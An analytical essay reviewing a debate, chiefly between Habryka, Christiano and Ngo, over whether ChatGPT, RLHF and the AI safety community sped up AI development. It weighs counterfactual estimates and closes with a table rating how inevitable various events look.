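Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought this unreasonable. He said that if Habryka gave as much weight to the transformer, Microsoft's decisions and every other important event, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

They disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano also conceded that independent effects partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it. If 100 events each move it up or down by $10 billion, the typical total change is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

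Christiano then estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Even Habryka, the critic, estimated a delay of just 8 to 16 weeks. His figure was higher because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

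Both men made these estimates in early 2023, before they could see how large the boom would be. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he learned how quickly it was gaining users. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If that boom would have started a year later without ChatGPT, both estimates were much too low. But Christiano thought people would have discovered how good the models were by the release of GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT.

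Christiano thought the underlying difference was that he believed "fundamentals matter more", while Habryka saw events as more "contingent and random". Their argument about John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, shows why this is hard to settle. Christiano said Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up the race.

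If Habryka is right, Christiano's replacement would have come from the same community. Christiano could then be correct that his own absence would have changed little, even if the absence of the whole community would have changed a lot. Another reader gave the opposite example, a company that needs both of its founders. Losing either founder would mean no company, so their individual effects add up to 200% of it. A person's share of responsibility for an outcome can therefore be smaller or larger than the difference he alone made to it.

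### The replies to Ngo

Ngo charges that safety researchers advanced capabilities far more than alignment. One reader replied that this needs no special explanation, because capabilities were easier to advance. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to make some people want to build it. If so, it isn't clear that the community made a mistake, since perhaps no available strategy would have produced a much better balance.

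This is one of the better arguments for inevitability, because it gives a mechanism that doesn't depend on any particular person. But some researchers held back. Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. An OpenAI researcher had earlier urged an open-source group not to publicise the discovery that models do better when they write out their reasoning, and now doubts that the request made any difference. Individuals could refuse, but refusing had drawbacks for them and often achieved little, so it is not surprising that most didn't.

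In other replies, forum writers argued that anyone who counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a harm of the safety movement must also count its benefits, including a public record of having taken the danger seriously for years and people whom governments can consult. Without the movement, they argued, the world might be facing the same risks slightly later and with much less preparation. One of Ngo's readers added that campaigners for a pause now benefit from being able to quote the heads of the labs on the danger.

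This is fair, since a world without the movement would lack its benefits as well as its harms. But the movement wins that comparison easily. A critic can reasonably ask about a closer alternative, in which the same people gave the same warnings and did most of the same safety research but refused to help build stronger models. That world would lack some of the benefits, since researchers learned a lot from studying large models, but many would remain.

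Any assumption about what would have happened otherwise has to apply to both the harm and the good that people did. One reader complained of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people assume that the harm they do would have happened anyway but the good would not. If Google would have built chatbots without the safety community, the community did less harm by helping to build them, but it also deserves less credit for the research those chatbots made possible, because researchers could have used Google's just as well.

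Ngo wants people to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. One reader replied that such reasoning is hard but has no good alternative. Ben-Menahem's *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* supports the reader, arguing that historians cannot do without counterfactuals because they need them to say that a person made a difference. Ngo's own claim that alignment researchers played a "major role" in advancing AI is hard to understand except as a counterfactual. Without knowing what would have happened otherwise, he can accuse people of reasoning badly but can't hold them responsible for the speed of the race.

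### Which claims of inevitability survive

The claims that hold up describe a kind of event without specifying who did it or when. These judgements are rough, and evidence could overturn each of them.

| Outcome | How stable it looks | Evidence that could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX | Low | Proof that he would have stolen in any business he ran |
| Some scandal over a donor | High | Similar movements that avoided one for decades |
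| A fraud that discredits the whole movement | Fairly low | A high rate of fraud among donors who earn to give |
| The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman | Low | Signs that a differently chosen board would also have acted |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading labs | Low | Founders' plans that didn't depend on one another |
| Some commercial race to build language models | High, though the date could have moved by years | Proof that Google and others would not have paid for large models |
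| Chatbots that learn from human preferences | High | Equally good chatbots trained in other ways |

Google's internal records from 2018 to 2022 would probably be the most useful evidence, because Hao and Ngo disagree about whether the race could have started anywhere but OpenAI. If Google's leaders were already planning to spend billions on such models, Ngo is right and the safety community mostly affected the timing. If they approved the money only because OpenAI frightened them, Hao's case is much stronger than it is now, and so is the case for blaming the people who helped OpenAI get started.
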